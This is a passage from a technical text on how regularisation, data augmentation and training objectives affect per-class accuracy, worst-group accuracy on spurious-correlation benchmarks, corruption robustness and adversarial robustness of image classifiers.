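Balestriero and colleagues also varied the strength of weight decay (10 runs per setting according to the preprint, 20 according to the published version). Again, accuracy rose for some classes and fell for others. They report the same pattern for dropout. The theorem cannot explain either result, because weight decay and dropout do not change the training images or their labels.

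Balestriero and colleagues found a significant loss from weight decay, at the 95% level, in 30.3% of classes for ResNet-50, 17.1% for DenseNet-121 and 78.8% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. These are too many classes for chance to be a plausible explanation. The loss for ConvNeXt-Tiny also seems too widespread to be a case of a few classes getting worse while the average improves. The weight decay used in that comparison was probably wrong for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

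Class size can explain little of the difference between classes. Pinto and colleagues found that stronger weight decay also slows the learning of rare tokens, but 896 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have exactly 1,300 training images, and the rest have somewhat fewer. In Alshammari and colleagues' experiments, weight decay worked by evening out the last-layer weights, but it does not seem to work that way here. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet already has last-layer weights of similar size for all classes.

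Variety within a class may matter more. Zhu and colleagues found that the features the network computes vary more within classes it handles badly. A varied class of 1,300 images may consist of 13 kinds with 100 images each, so every kind is fairly rare. The fault-log formula gives a rough idea of the effect. With 1.3 million images and λ = 0.0001, a feature shared by all 1,300 images would keep 91% of its weight, while one found in only 100 would keep 43%. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on a deep network.

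Perhaps any change to training would shift accuracy between similar classes. D'Angelo and colleagues' work suggests that weight decay acts partly like a change in the learning rate. A useful control would be to vary the learning rate itself and count how many classes get worse.

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy based on how much features vary within each class. Before computing the loss, they divide the classifier's scores by a number that is larger for classes with more varied features. This shrinks the margin, which is the right class's lead over the runner-up, so training has to widen it. A second term in the loss draws the features of each class closer together. For a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, accuracy on the hardest third of ImageNet classes rose from 52.6% to 55.9%, and on the easiest third from 88.5% to 89.9%. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 35.9 to 34.0 percentage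 points. The experiments don't show whether the method reverses the drops in accuracy caused by strong cropping or weight decay.

### Choosing the strength of a regulariser

If aₖ(s) is the validation accuracy on class k at strength s, the average that engineers usually maximise is

a(s) = (1/1000) Σₖ aₖ(s)

If average accuracy changes smoothly with the amount of regularisation, its slope is zero at the peak, so the slopes for the 1,000 classes add up to zero there. Unless all of those slopes are zero, adding regularisation at that point makes some classes worse while others still improve. This is almost inevitable, so the question is how much the classes disagree.

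The standard ResNet-50 reached an average accuracy of 77.14% with the 8% crop limit and 77.29% with 10%, the best single limit. Balestriero and colleagues calculate that the average would be 79.37% if each class could have its own best limit. That further gain of 2.08 percentage points is about 14 times the gain from changing the limit from 8% to 10%. No single network achieves it, and some of it reflects luck, because it comes from picking the best result for each class.

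The best choice also depends on how much harm each mistake does, as with the two fracture classifiers. In Kirichenko and colleagues' results, the 8% limit is best if all mistakes are equally harmful. If a mistake on one of the 50 affected classes does more than about twice the harm of another mistake, adjusting the limit for 50 classes causes less expected harm. If it does more than about 16 times the harm, the 60% limit for every class is better still, although its average accuracy is more than two points lower.

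Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class. The comparison should count each class's false positives as well as its false negatives, because the class that needs milder augmentation is often not the one that lost accuracy. If engineers will adapt the network to another task, they should compare on that task's classes. Where some classes are critical, engineers can also set a minimum accuracy for each, then choose the augmentation strength with the best average accuracy among those that meet every minimum.

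Measuring accuracy by class requires enough test images of each class. With 50 photographs of a class, the 95% margin around an accuracy of 50% is about 14 points either way, too wide to detect most of the losses described here. With 1,000 photographs, it is about three points. Even then, accuracy by class can hide a failure on a group that the labels do not identify, such as birds photographed against an unusual background.

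## Birds on the wrong background: regularisation and the worst-served group

A network that seems to recognise ducks may only have learned to recognise lakes. It is then relying on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the right answer that holds for most of the training data even though the feature isn't what makes the answer right. Such a network can do well on average and still fail on examples where the link doesn't hold.

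Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created a set of images called Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, a later study that uses the same images, list the size of each group:

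| Group | Training images | Share of training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |

The test images show each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them fairly well. Sagawa and colleagues calculate the average accuracy they report by weighting the four groups by their shares of the training images.

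### Average loss and worst-group loss

Let L_g(θ) be the average training loss on group g, n_g the number of training images in that group and n the total. Ordinary training minimises

Σ_g (n_g/n) L_g(θ)

This is the average loss over all images, written out by group. Landbirds on land count 62 times as much as waterbirds on land, because there are 62 times as many images of them.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group instead:

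max_g L_g(θ)

The loss on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The same holds for error rates. If a network is right at least 85% of the time in every group, it will be right at least 85% of the time in any mixture, as long as the images within each group stay the same. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower limit on accuracy under the kind of shift in the fracture example, where the second hospital had more infants.

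The worst group can change from one step to the next, which would make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give every group a weight q_g and adjust the weights gradually. For a training example from group g with loss ℓ, the computer calculates

q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q ℓ), then rescales all the weights to add up to 1
θ ← θ − η q_g ∇ℓ

where η_q sets how fast the group weights change. A group with a high loss gains weight, and its examples then change the network more. The calculation adds less than 5% to the training time. It needs a group label for every training image, but the finished network works without them.

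### What a strong L2 penalty does to the rarest group

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with both objectives, once with the standard L2 penalty (λ = 0.0001) and once with a very strong one (λ = 1). They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and used no data augmentation. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Objective | L2 penalty | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
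|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Standard | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Group DRO | Standard | 97.4 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Average loss | Strong | 95.7 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Group DRO | Strong | 96.6 | 97.5 | 84.6 |

With ordinary training, the strong penalty reduced average accuracy by less than two points but worst-group accuracy by almost 39. With group DRO, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy by nearly eight points.

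In both cases, the penalty narrowed the worst group's generalisation gap, which is the difference between training and test accuracy. Under ordinary training, the gap fell from 40 percentage points to about 14, but only because the network now did badly on the training images too. An engineer who looked only at the gap would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had worked.

When Sagawa and colleagues strengthened the penalty, they also lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its previous value to keep training stable. Each step therefore shrank the weights about 100 times as much as before, rather than the 10,000 times the stronger penalty would have caused alone. Both objectives used the same settings, so the comparison between them is fair, but the comparison between the two penalties is harder to interpret because the learning rate changed too.

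### Why the training objective matters more once the network cannot fit everything

A network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, so it is nearly optimal under both objectives. It can do this by relying on the background for most images and memorising the exceptions. Memorising 56 waterbirds on land helps a little with new ones, as Feldman's theory would predict, but much less than learning what a waterbird looks like.

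A strong penalty stops the network from fitting every image, and the objective then determines which ones it gets wrong. Suppose the network could learn only one of two rules. The first uses the background, so it gets every image right when the background matches the bird and every other image wrong. Its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is zero. The second uses the bird's shape and is right 93% of the time in every group. We would choose the first rule if we judged by average accuracy, but the second if we judged by the worst group.

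The actual results are less extreme but follow the same pattern. With ordinary training and the strong penalty, the network got 2.4% of the training images wrong, or about 115. Its worst-group accuracy of 35.7% means it got 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land right. The 36 it got wrong are almost a third of all its mistakes, but they lower average accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the fault-log formula, group DRO would replace the blocked vent's share of the entries (0.0002) with q_g. At a q_g of 0.1, the vent's weight would keep 99% of its value instead of 17%.

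Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brings no improvement when the network fits every training image. This is not true of their Waterbirds results, where group DRO was already 17 points better with the standard penalty. Perhaps the two objectives lead to different networks because they change training before the loss reaches zero. The claim does hold for the next data set.

### Hair colour and sentence pairs

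In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. In MultiNLI, the network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nothing", so the rarest group is implied sentences that contain such a word, which make up 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

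Sagawa and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for CelebA and BERT for MultiNLI. They also tried early stopping, which means ending training before the network fits all the examples. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Data set and regularisation | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
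| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, one pass only | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, three passes instead of 20 | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

On CelebA, the strong penalty raised the average accuracy of ordinary training by one percentage point. An engineer who tuned the penalty on average accuracy would have chosen it, even though the network still got more than 60% of blond men wrong. Accuracy on that group fell from 41.1% to 37.8%, a difference of six of the 180 test photographs of blond men, which could be chance, but the rise to 86.7% with group DRO is far too large to be chance.

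Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with seven L2 penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar or lower each time. They don't explain why. Early stopping did improve worst-group accuracy, but only together with group DRO. BERT also used dropout, yet in the standard runs of 20 passes through the training data it still classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. Dropout at its usual strength was therefore too weak to make the choice of training objective matter.

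Sagawa and colleagues tuned ordinary training for the worst-served group by choosing the penalty and the length of training that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Its worst-group accuracy was then 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. Tuning a regulariser for the rare group is therefore a poor substitute for training with an objective that protects it.

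### Making more allowance for small groups

Even with group DRO and a strong penalty, the difference between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried minimising

max_g [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

where C is a constant chosen on validation data. The added term stands for the extra loss to expect on new images, which is larger for small groups. With C = 2, it is about 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training has to push the loss on the small group lower. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA the gain was about one point.

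A simpler method is to sample every group equally often during training. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far below group DRO. On MultiNLI it was only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Equal sampling fixes each group's weight in advance, but some groups are harder to learn and need more weight than their size suggests.

Another option is a regulariser that penalises use of the background itself. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, call theirs SCER. It uses the features that the network computes just before its last layer, averaged over each group. The difference between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water shows how the background changes these features. The difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background shows how the bird changes them.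 SCER minimises

L_worst + λ_s · S − λ_c · B

where L_worst is the worst-group loss, S measures how strongly the last layer's weights follow the background, B does the same for the bird, and λ_s and λ_c are adjustable strengths.

Park and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 76.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 78.6%, 89.0% and 76.0% for group DRO. The differences on CelebA and MultiNLI are small. The large difference on Waterbirds depends on a weak result for group DRO, since Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% with it in 2019 after careful tuning.

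### When groups are badly named or missing

All these methods need someone to name the groups beforehand, though the names need not be perfect. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant features, such as glasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these gave 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. But wearing lipstick is closely related to gender, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if nobody had thought of gender or anything like it.

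A group also needs examples. If a group has none, it has no training loss, so it can never be the group with the highest loss. Park and colleagues tested this on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the colour usually matches the label. They removed one of the four combinations of label and colour from the training data:

| Method | Worst group, all four combinations in training | Worst group, one combination missing |
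|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 9.7% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 44.1% |
| SCER | 73.6% | 59.6% |

The first column is for data in which 80% of the colours match, so the two columns differ in more than the missing group. SCER performed best, but the training data included both labels and both colours, though never in that combination. Inputs with an entirely new feature would be harder, because the training data would contain nothing from which to calculate that feature's effect.

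### Finding groups without labels

Labelling every background is slow, and someone first has to suspect that the background matters. Many methods therefore look for rare groups among the network's own mistakes. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network that counts those examples more heavily. On CelebA, the method didn't need group labels for training, but it depended on them for choosing its settings. Its worst-group accuracy was 81.1% when its developers tuned it using group labels on the validation set. Luo and colleagues report 40.6% without any group labels, which is lower than the 44.6% they got with ordinary training.

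Two methods published in 2026 do much better without group labels. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) first train an ordinary network. They then split each class's training examples into an "easy" branch, which the network classified correctly, and a "hard" branch, which it misclassified, and train a separate output for each branch. The output with the highest score gives both the predicted class and the branch. The hard landbird branch received 82% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird branch received 74% of the waterbirds on land.

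Garg and colleagues also calculate when mistakes are a good clue. Suppose the background matches the bird in a share ρ of the images, and the first network follows the background except in a small share ε. The share of mismatched images among its mistakes is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%. If only one image in a thousand were mismatched, it would be about 5%, and ordinary mistakes would far outnumber the rare examples. The method also fails if the rare examples are easy to learn, because the first network then gets them right. On a set of handwritten digits with few 8s, the method scored 93.7%, no better than the 93.9% from ordinary training.

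Luo and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses data augmentation. They sort the images of each class into clusters with a pretrained image model, then train an image generator to produce more pictures from any cluster. They add generated pictures, mostly from rare clusters, to the classifier's training data. Finally, they retrain the classifier's last layer on a generated set in which every group of similar clusters has the same number of pictures. This step relies on an earlier finding that a classifier trained in the ordinary way often learns the features of the bird, but its last layer gives too much weight to the background.

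On Waterbirds, adding generic generated pictures of waterbirds and landbirds lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 70.5%, while adding generated pictures chosen by cluster raised it to 77.5%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the drop may be due to chance. Retraining the last layer produced most of the full method's improvement, especially on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 49.8% before that step and 85.7% with the full method.

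| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Easy and hard branches | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% |

The two newer methods come within about three points of group DRO, but we shouldn't read much into small differences in this table. Across these papers, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% to 73.2% for ordinary training with standard or tuned settings, and from 76.9% to 91.4% for group DRO. Luo and colleagues say SAGE beats all earlier methods that use no group labels, but Garg and colleagues list one such earlier method, ExMap, at 92.5% on Waterbirds.

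SAGE also draws on a lot of outside knowledge, because its image model and generator were both trained on huge collections of pictures, which probably include ducks on grass. It may work less well for images that are rare on the web, such as those from an unusual industrial sensor.

### Tuning with two examples of the rare group

The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately made it less skewed than the training set, and warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if both were equally skewed.

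Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods under those harder conditions. Most of their data sets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. The rarest group made up 1%, or eight training images and two validation images. One set consisted of tissue samples from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. Most of the cancer samples came from one hospital, so a network could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the cancer.

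With two validation images, accuracy on the rare group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one network is right 90% of the time on this group and another 60%. If their mistakes are independent, the worse network will score at least as well as the better one about 45% of the time. Delzer and Bender conclude that tuning is unreliable when the validation set contains so few examples from the rare group. They also tested a tool that labels the groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each answer. It performed poorly on complex features and very small groups.

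The method that worked most consistently in Delzer and Bender's tests also generates new training images. It alters an image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If only the background has changed, for example, the altered image goes into the training data with its old label. This can create examples for a group that has none, but it requires a teacher who knows the right answers. Bender helped develop the method, so an independent test would be useful. The comparison with group DRO also differs slightly from the original experiments, because Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the spurious correlation.

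Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels, even if training doesn't use them. Luo and colleagues could report 89.5% on Waterbirds because the test images have background labels. When they retrained only the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 84.1% with 8 generated pictures per cluster, 88.6% with 12 and 85.9% with 16. Without group labels, an engineer could not have measured which number of pictures was best for the worst group, or given a worst-group accuracy in a safety case.

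## Corrupted photographs: when the test disturbance differs from the training one

Fog, frost on the lens and a shaky camera change how a photograph looks without changing its subject. A network trained on clear photographs may have seen few or no such pictures. Data augmentation is the obvious remedy, because a computer can blur or darken any training image. It is harder to establish whether this also protects the network against disturbances that were not added during training.

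### ImageNet-C: 15 kinds of damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the usual test, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They damaged ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. This makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. They ask other researchers not to train on these corruptions but allow other kinds of augmentation.

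Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network f with AlexNet. For corruption c it is

CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c}(f) / Σₛ E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

where E_{s,c} is the error rate at severity s. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and a ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. On undamaged photographs, the ResNet-50 had an error of 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, a reduction of almost half. Its score on damaged photographs was just under a quarter better than AlexNet's, so the relative improvement there was only about half as large. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much the error rose because of the damage, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

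This score is still an average that weights all 15 corruptions equally. A camera on a snow plough and one in a warehouse would need very different weightings.

### AugMix

Training on one kind of damage often gives little protection against another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work by Vasiljevic and colleagues, who found that training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to handle other types. In *AugMix* (2019), Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues therefore tried to make the altered images as varied as possible.

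For each photograph x, AugMix makes three altered copies, applying between one and three random operations to each, such as a rotation or a shift. It blends the copies using random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, and then blends the result with the original:

x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·Σᵢ wᵢ·tᵢ(x)

Here tᵢ is the i-th chain of operations and m is a random number between 0 and 1. A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, so that its label no longer fits. Blending keeps the result close to the original.

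The network processes the original and two such mixtures, and an extra term in the loss penalises it for giving different answers. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three lists of probabilities and M is their average, the penalty is proportional to

⅓ [KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) + KL(p₃‖M)]

where KL measures how far one list of probabilities is from another.

Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from training every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including changes in contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, training with random chains of the remaining operations reduced one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending reduced it to 13.1%, and adding a penalty for inconsistent answers reduced it further to 11.2%.

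AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on undamaged photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. The reduction in corruption error would be about a third smaller if measured against Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50, which also had an error of 23.9% on undamaged photographs but a mean corruption error of 76.7%.

### How similar the augmentations are to the test

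AugMix has no blur operation, but it can blend shifted copies of a photograph, and the result looks much like motion blur. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) examines how much of the improvement on corrupted photographs comes from such similarities between training augmentations and test corruptions.

They needed a way to compare transformations. For any transformation t, they calculated how far it shifts the features in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, averaged over a set of images:

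f(t) = Eₓ[h(t(x)) − h(x)]

where h(x) is the list of features for image x. Two transformations are similar if they shift the features in similar ways, even if they change different pixels. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

d = min_{a ∈ A} ‖f(a) − E_c[f(c)]‖

where A is a sample of 100,000 transformations from the scheme, and the average is over random instances c of the corruption. Only the closest transformation counts, however rarely the scheme produces it.

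A small experiment supports using the minimum. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on images with either impulse noise (scattered bright pixels) or motion blur, in varying proportions. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. This fits Feldman's argument that networks can benefit from memorising rare examples.

Mintun and colleagues then formed every possible subset of nine basic transformations, five geometric and four affecting colour, which gave 2⁹ = 512 augmentation schemes. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each scheme and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that the schemes had the same order on both measures. It was 0.90 for impulse noise, and the three exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation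 (0.35).

The correlation alone doesn't prove that similarity causes the improvement. A scheme with more transformations tends to be closer to every corruption, and its variety might help for other reasons. But the effects of individual transformations were specific to the type of corruption. Including solarisation, which also adds bright pixels to a picture, greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise and hardly changed the distance to motion blur. Including sideways shifts brought the scheme much closer to motion blur, with little effect on the distance to impulse noise.

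In another test, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on fixed sets of AugMix transformations. A random set of about 1,000 worked as well as the full scheme, which would have produced some 5 million. Choosing the transformations most similar to the test corruptions improved accuracy by about one percentage point, while choosing the least similar lowered it by about five.

### Ten unfamiliar corruptions of equal difficulty

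If similarity explains part of the gain on ImageNet-C, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, each at ten severities. They sampled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten corruptions at five severities, and kept only those on which a network with ordinary augmentation had an average error within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. Then they picked the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C, including checkerboard patterns, sparkles and the distortion of light through moving water. They chose the selection method before looking at how any special augmentation performed.

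These are the error rates for ResNet-50 in per cent. The last column compares the improvement over ordinary augmentation on the new set with the improvement on ImageNet-C.

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar set | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Pictures repainted in other styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
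| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of each picture. It matched AugMix on ImageNet-C, whose 15 corruptions include three kinds of noise. On the dissimilar set, its error was 4.2 percentage points higher than AugMix's and only 1.1 points lower than the baseline's. The ImageNet-C results alone would have given an engineer no reason to prefer AugMix.

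Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. On the new set, the error rose by 1.1 points for one, barely changed for another and fell by 2.3 to 3.4 points for the other three, so the new set is not simply harder.

All these augmentations still beat the baseline on the dissimilar set, and the broader schemes generally kept more of their improvement. Mintun and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: a broad scheme is more likely to contain something similar to an unanticipated corruption, and a few similar examples are often enough. Adding dissimilar transformations barely reduces accuracy, so a broad scheme is a sensible precaution when engineers can't predict the disturbance.

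The improvement varies by corruption, however. Almost half of AugMix's gain on the dissimilar set comes from blue noise, a pattern of dark specks, on which its error was 43.2% compared with 68.6% for the baseline. On "inverse sparkles", the error was 76.4% with AugMix and 76.7% without. If blue noise and the checkerboard were left out, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be practically no better than the baseline, with errors of 57.3% and 57.2% compared with 57.4%. AugMix would still be about three points better.

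Mintun and colleagues compare this to ordinary overfitting, with the augmentations as the training set and the corruptions as a test set of only 15 examples. Researchers who keep developing augmentations against the same 15 corruptions need a separate set of corruptions for the final test, just as they need separate photographs.

A theoretical result by Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, has a similar limitation. It applies to augmentations that cover the immediate surroundings of each training image. In simplified form, it says that with high probability

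error in use < error on augmented training images + ½ Div(D, T) + C

where C depends on the complexity of the network and the amount of data, and shrinks as the augmentation covers a wider area. Div measures the largest difference between the training distribution D and the operating distribution T, and augmentation doesn't change it. Suppose 5% of the inputs in use are of a kind that never occurs in D. Then ½ Div is at least 0.05, so the bound allows the network to get all of those inputs wrong.

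### Robustness results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use the dissimilar corruptions as a second test, at least for small images. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, added computer-generated pictures to the training data and repainted some of the images in the style of paintings. They combined this with TrivialAugment, which applies random transformations. The table shows the improvement over ordinary augmentation, in percentage points of accuracy:

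| Augmentation | CIFAR-10, original corruptions | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | CIFAR-100, original corruptions | CIFAR-100, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrivialAugment | 15.6 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| Siedel and colleagues' method | 19.8 | 15.6 | 23.0 | 15.0 |
| Random erasing | 1.3 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 3.1 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 11.4 |

The first two methods again helped less on the dissimilar corruptions, but they kept most of their improvement. The last two, random erasing and CutMix, helped more on them. Random erasing blanks out part of a picture, and CutMix pastes in a piece of another one. The dissimilar set for CIFAR-10 includes lines and checkerboards, which also hide parts of the picture, so similarity may explain this result too. Corruptions that differ from ImageNet-C can still resemble a training augmentation. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for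 each method, so the accuracies are probably a little too high.

Large image models present a different problem, because their training data may already contain many of the test corruptions. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that models combining vision and language cope fairly well with many common corruptions, presumably because they saw similar images in training. Snow, noise and some kinds of blur affected them more. A kind of blurred photograph that was unexpected for a network trained on ImageNet may appear occasionally, or even often, in the training data of a model trained on pictures from the web. Researchers have therefore begun to design new tests, such as *LAION-C* (2025), for models trained on web-scale data.

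Large models also differ considerably in how well they handle corrupted photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several by training a simple classifier on the features that each model computes. Two of them, PEcore and SigLIP 2, had accuracies of 89.3% and 89.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but scored 22.7 and 30.0 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. DINOv3 itself had the best corruption score, 19.6, with a slightly lower ordinary accuracy of 88.4%, so ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to which of these models handled corruption best.

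Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. They tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edits, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness. They measured how far each edit shifts the list of numbers a model uses to represent a picture, and found that the models were generally not robust. The edits also lowered accuracy on tasks that use those numbers. Further training improved robustness without making the models less useful, so remedies similar to augmentation can still help models of this size.

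### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make the network give a wrong answer. ImageNet-C measures average accuracy over a list of corruptions, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging change within a small size limit.

In a linear model, an attacker can change the score far more than random noise of the same size does. Suppose the score adds up 1,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.03. An attacker who chooses each pixel's direction can make all the changes add up and move the score by 1. Training on random noise would therefore expose the network to very little of what an attacker can do.

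*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that this kind of linear behaviour is enough to make networks vulnerable. It also reports that dropout did not significantly reduce the vulnerability.

Weight decay had mixed results. In the linear example, halving every weight would halve the attacker's effect, but it would also halve the score. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) describes an early experiment with an L1 penalty, which shrinks weights by a fixed amount instead of in proportion to their size. At a strength of 0.0025 the network could not fit its training data, and weaker penalties did not help. In a newer test on a small network for handwritten digits, a simple task, raising the strength of an L2 penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 was useful because an attacker had to change the images more, but the attacker could still succeed.

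A more direct defence is adversarial training, which minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

At each step of adversarial training, the computer searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that increases the loss most, and then trains the network on the changed image. Like group DRO, this method trains on the worst case instead of the average. In Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of four networks on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the average error on undamaged images from 5.4% to 17.3%, and lowered the error on ordinary corruptions only from 29.0% to 27.2%.

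Adversarial training also overfits. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that, after a certain point, further training makes a network better at resisting attacks on training images but worse at resisting attacks on new ones. They tried L1 and L2 penalties, mixup and cutout (which blanks out part of each picture), but none of these did better than stopping training early. The one partial exception was combining augmentation with extra unlabelled images, which sometimes beat early stopping but gave results that varied greatly from one pass through the data to the next.

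More data has since proved the better remedy. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that this overfitting disappeared on CIFAR-10 when the training data included 500,000 additional images that another model had labelled. According to Siedel and colleagues, all the leading models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, now use generated images to resist adversarial attacks. The 2020 result still holds for regularisers applied to the original data, but training can now achieve better results.

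### Dropout as a warning signal

If a network can't handle every disturbance, it would help to know when its answer is unreliable. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed using dropout for this. Their method leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network many times with different masks. The average of the answers serves as the prediction, and their variance as a measure of uncertainty. They justified this as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which considers all the weight settings that the data make plausible instead of only one. A system could then hand an input to a person if the variance was too high. A later section discusses such run-time monitors as part of a safety case.

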